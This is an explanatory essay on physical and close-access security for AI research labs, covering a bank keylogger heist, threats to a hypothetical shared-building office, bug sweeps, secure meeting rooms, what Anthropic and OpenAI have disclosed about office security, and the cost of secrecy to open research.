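The hackers first visited around September. They loaded the software from USB sticks, according to Graham Cluley's *Jail for gang who attempted £229m bank robbery*. When a colleague asked O'Donoghue why the men were there, he said they had come to play late-night poker. The software saved keystrokes and screenshots in a file on each computer. It sent nothing out through the firewall, so the bank's security systems didn't notice it, and neither did its antivirus software.

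Three or four weeks later, the hackers came back for the passwords and tried to send the money to 20 accounts in 10 countries. They made a mistake in the transfer, and the bank's system required a confirmation that never came. Staff discovered the break-in because the hackers had cut network cables to slow the investigation. O'Donoghue had made the security cameras less sensitive to motion but forgot two or three, which filmed all three men.

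A spy who only wanted to read research would have had no reason to cut cables or move money, so the bank might never have checked its cameras. The break-in required one dishonest guard, a few visits, and a keylogger that, according to its German designer, nobody had paid for. A background check would probably not have helped, since the guard, O'Donoghue, had no known criminal record. The gang recruited him after people heard him bragging about his job in pubs.

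Giving someone other than the guard control of the cameras would have helped. Computers that run only approved programs would probably have blocked the keylogger, and Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had added this control to its own devices. The bank later introduced one-time passwords and fingerprint checks. These make a recorded password useless, but they wouldn't stop a spy from reading research in saved screenshots.

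### A research team in a shared building

Suppose an AI company has 40 researchers on the sixth and seventh floors of an office building in a large city. Other companies rent the floors above and below, and the landlord runs the lobby and hires the cleaners. The models run in a distant data center. Several researchers travel to conferences each month, and most work from home part of the week.

The office Wi-Fi reaches the neighbors. In the nearest neighbor case, Russian hackers used a laptop across the street, and this office's closest neighbor is just a floor away. The cheapest useful control is to let a device join only if it holds a digital certificate from the company, so a stolen password isn't enough. This doesn't protect against a company laptop that a hacker already controls, or against flaws in the radio equipment. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips that let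 someone nearby run code on a phone before it joined a network. In late 2025 a flaw in a Google Bluetooth feature let attackers connect to other people's headphones and eavesdrop. Prompt updates fix such flaws once someone has reported them.

Altered keyboards, chargers and cables are harder to notice. The company can buy these itself, hand them out and ban all others, which stops a researcher from using a free charger from a conference. But a night cleaner could still swap a cable for an identical-looking one with an implant. Numbered seals on the cables would make that harder, but only if someone checks the numbers. RAND recommends periodically inspecting the few computers with access to the most valuable work, which can include taking them apart.

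A hidden microphone is most useful where people discuss unfinished research. The cheapest precaution is to hold those conversations in one plain interior room and leave phones outside. The room should have no video-conferencing system, because a hacker can turn one into a microphone. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron touch panels, then common in hotels and conference rooms, that could have let hackers do this.

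An interior room doesn't help if it has already been bugged, and builders have the best opportunity to bug it. In 2004 Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and hid microphones in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Our imaginary company should therefore watch its contractors most closely when they fit out the office. It should also choose a room on the sixth floor, where its own staff work above and on every side, so a stranger could drill in only from below.

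Researchers at conferences leave laptops in hotel rooms, which staff can enter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that states often gain access to devices at airports under the pretext of a security check. The cheapest control is for the company to issue a travel laptop that has no research files on it and no access to internal code, and to erase the laptop after the trip. Disk encryption also helps, but it doesn't stop an intruder from adding hardware that records the password the next time the owner types it.

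A travel laptop still exposes whatever its owner does on it, including email. In Lausanne, the GRU used a laptop on hotel Wi-Fi to get into an office network in Canada, so the travel laptop's login should not give access to anything important at home. Researchers may also reveal secrets in conversation at the hotel bar, because they are used to discussing their work and may not know which details the company considers secret. A short list of forbidden topics before each trip would probably help more than a long lecture on espionage.

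Homes are the hardest to protect, because the company doesn't control the locks, the guests or the other people who live there. A burglar might steal a laptop, or someone posing as a repairman might tamper with one and leave it in place. The simplest control is to make the most sensitive files available only from the office, so researchers can still do ordinary work at home but an intruder there finds less. This doesn't stop someone from befriending, bribing or threatening a researcher, so staff also need someone they can tell about a suspicious approach without fear of punishment, even if they have already said too much.

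Limiting what each person knows reduces the damage from all of these attacks. In RAND's example, a data researcher needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. At a company without limits, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends a summary that answers only the question, so a spy who gets into the researcher's laptop finds the summary, not the recipe. This takes some time but no equipment.

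### What a sweep can find

A technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) team records the radio signals in a room and looks for any it can't explain. It passes a nonlinear junction detector over walls and furniture to find hidden electronics, tests the phone and network wiring, and opens sockets, lamps and ceiling panels. A thermal camera can reveal heat from a running device.

A sweep works well against a transmitter that is switched on, an unfamiliar Wi-Fi device or a recorder taped under a table. It works less well against a bug inside a television or conference phone, because the detector also responds to the ordinary electronics. A device that only records gives off no radio signal, but someone has to come back for it, as the hackers did at Sumitomo Mitsui. A spy who learns of the sweep in advance can switch off a transmitter, as the Soviets could in Moscow, so only a few people should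 know the date.

A sweep of a room for bugs doesn't normally detect malware on a laptop or phone, a directional microphone across the street, or an employee who repeats what was said. One maker advertises a handheld directional microphone with a range of 150 meters, though a closed window should shorten that considerably.

Sweeps also go out of date quickly. If a team searches every three months and a spy plants a bug on a random day, the bug will work for an average of a month and a half before the next sweep. If each sweep has only an even chance of finding it, the average rises to four and a half months. The true average may be longer, because a team that misses a bug once will probably miss it again with the same equipment.

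It makes sense to search a room just before an important meeting and then control who enters. RAND's level 4 also includes permanent radio monitoring. In a shared building, the monitor would pick up the neighbors' phones and Wi-Fi too, so someone would have to learn which signals are normal and investigate the rest.

### How a secure meeting room works

Sound escapes through the weakest part of a room. In many offices the walls stop at a drop ceiling, so speech passes over them into the next room. A secure room needs heavy walls that run from the concrete floor to the concrete ceiling, a solid door with seals on every side, and bends or baffles in the air ducts.

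Ordinary speech measures about 60 decibels a meter from the speaker. A wall that blocks 45 decibels leaves about 15 on the other side, well below the background noise of even a quiet office. A spy could still press a sensitive microphone against the wall to pick up its vibrations. Small devices attached to the walls, windows and ducts can mask those vibrations with random noise. Random noise is better than music because an eavesdropper with a copy of the song could subtract it from the recording.

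Some rooms also have radio shielding against hidden transmitters and retroreflectors. The shielding also stops phones from connecting, but a phone can still record the meeting and send the file later, so phones should stay outside. The government's ICD 705 rules go further than most companies need, and RAND requires them only at level 5.

Our imaginary company could soundproof one room without rebuilding two floors. But if people had to book that room a week ahead, they would talk in the corridor instead. A few small rooms with good doors might therefore protect more conversations than a single excellent one.

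### What AI companies have said about their offices

Anthropic has published the most specific plans. In October 2024, it said on its Responsible Scaling Policy page that it would conduct regular TSCM sweeps, check its premises for intruders, hire testers to try to break in, and give employees keyboards and other accessories from trusted sources. These plans were not binding. NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had confirmed setting up a risk council and an in-house security team, which it had also promised. The article doesn't say whether the company confirmed the sweeps.

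In May 2025, Anthropic said the security threats it had considered included office break-ins to steal devices or plant surveillance implants. It described layered office security, monitoring and procedures for guests. About 5% of its staff worked on security. Employees who need access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A stolen laptop is therefore not enough to reach the weights, although it might reveal research. These measures were for the ASL-3 standard, which isn't meant to stop targeted operations by states.

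On October 19, 2026, Anthropic said it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security practices, mostly to learn how much those practices would reduce productivity. It said it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls." Building a secure room takes longer than changing most software, though leaving physical security for later may still be sensible.

OpenAI's security measures are known mainly from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had tightened its control of information and its vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI introduced biometric locks and "information tenting," which limits each project to people with specific permission. Design & Reuse reports that while OpenAI was developing a model code-named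 Strawberry, staff were not supposed to discuss it in open office areas unless they were sure that everyone listening had permission.

OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers, in January 2025. Door locks and quiet offices help against spies in the building, but they don't prevent that kind of copying, because anyone can collect answers from a public chatbot.

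Outsiders can't tell how well these protections work. Anthropic removes some details from its published safety plans to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, but without such details, a company with weak office security can look much the same as one with strong security.

### The cost to open research

AI research has depended on people sharing half-finished ideas, and many of these rules make that harder. One OpenAI employee said of the secrecy around Strawberry that "you either had everything or nothing," according to Design & Reuse. A researcher who is told nothing can't spot a colleague's mistake or notice that two teams are solving the same problem. If governments make such rules compulsory, smaller companies may suffer most. According to a separate RAND study of AI security policy, overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

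RAND expects this conflict to be worse for ideas than for weights. A company can confine weights to a few machines, but protecting ideas means restricting conversations, documents and travel. RAND's experts disagreed, partly by background, about whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it, while most from intelligence work thought these measures essential against states. The intelligence veterans have seen more close-access operations, but they may be used to workplaces where secrecy matters more than speed.

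The objection is strong against rules that cover everything. Some techniques lose their value within weeks because somebody else discovers them, and a company gains little by guarding those as closely as a method that could save it a year. The objection is much weaker against Wi-Fi certificates, travel laptops and window blinds, which hardly affect how researchers talk to each other. Strict rules make more sense for a small number of projects, each with an end date so that the restrictions don't continue after the information stops being secret.

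Nobody has published good figures on how much these rules slow research. Anthropic's prototypes could provide some, but they mostly test isolated computer systems, so they won't show how much work slows when researchers have to leave their phones at the door and can't talk about their work at lunch.
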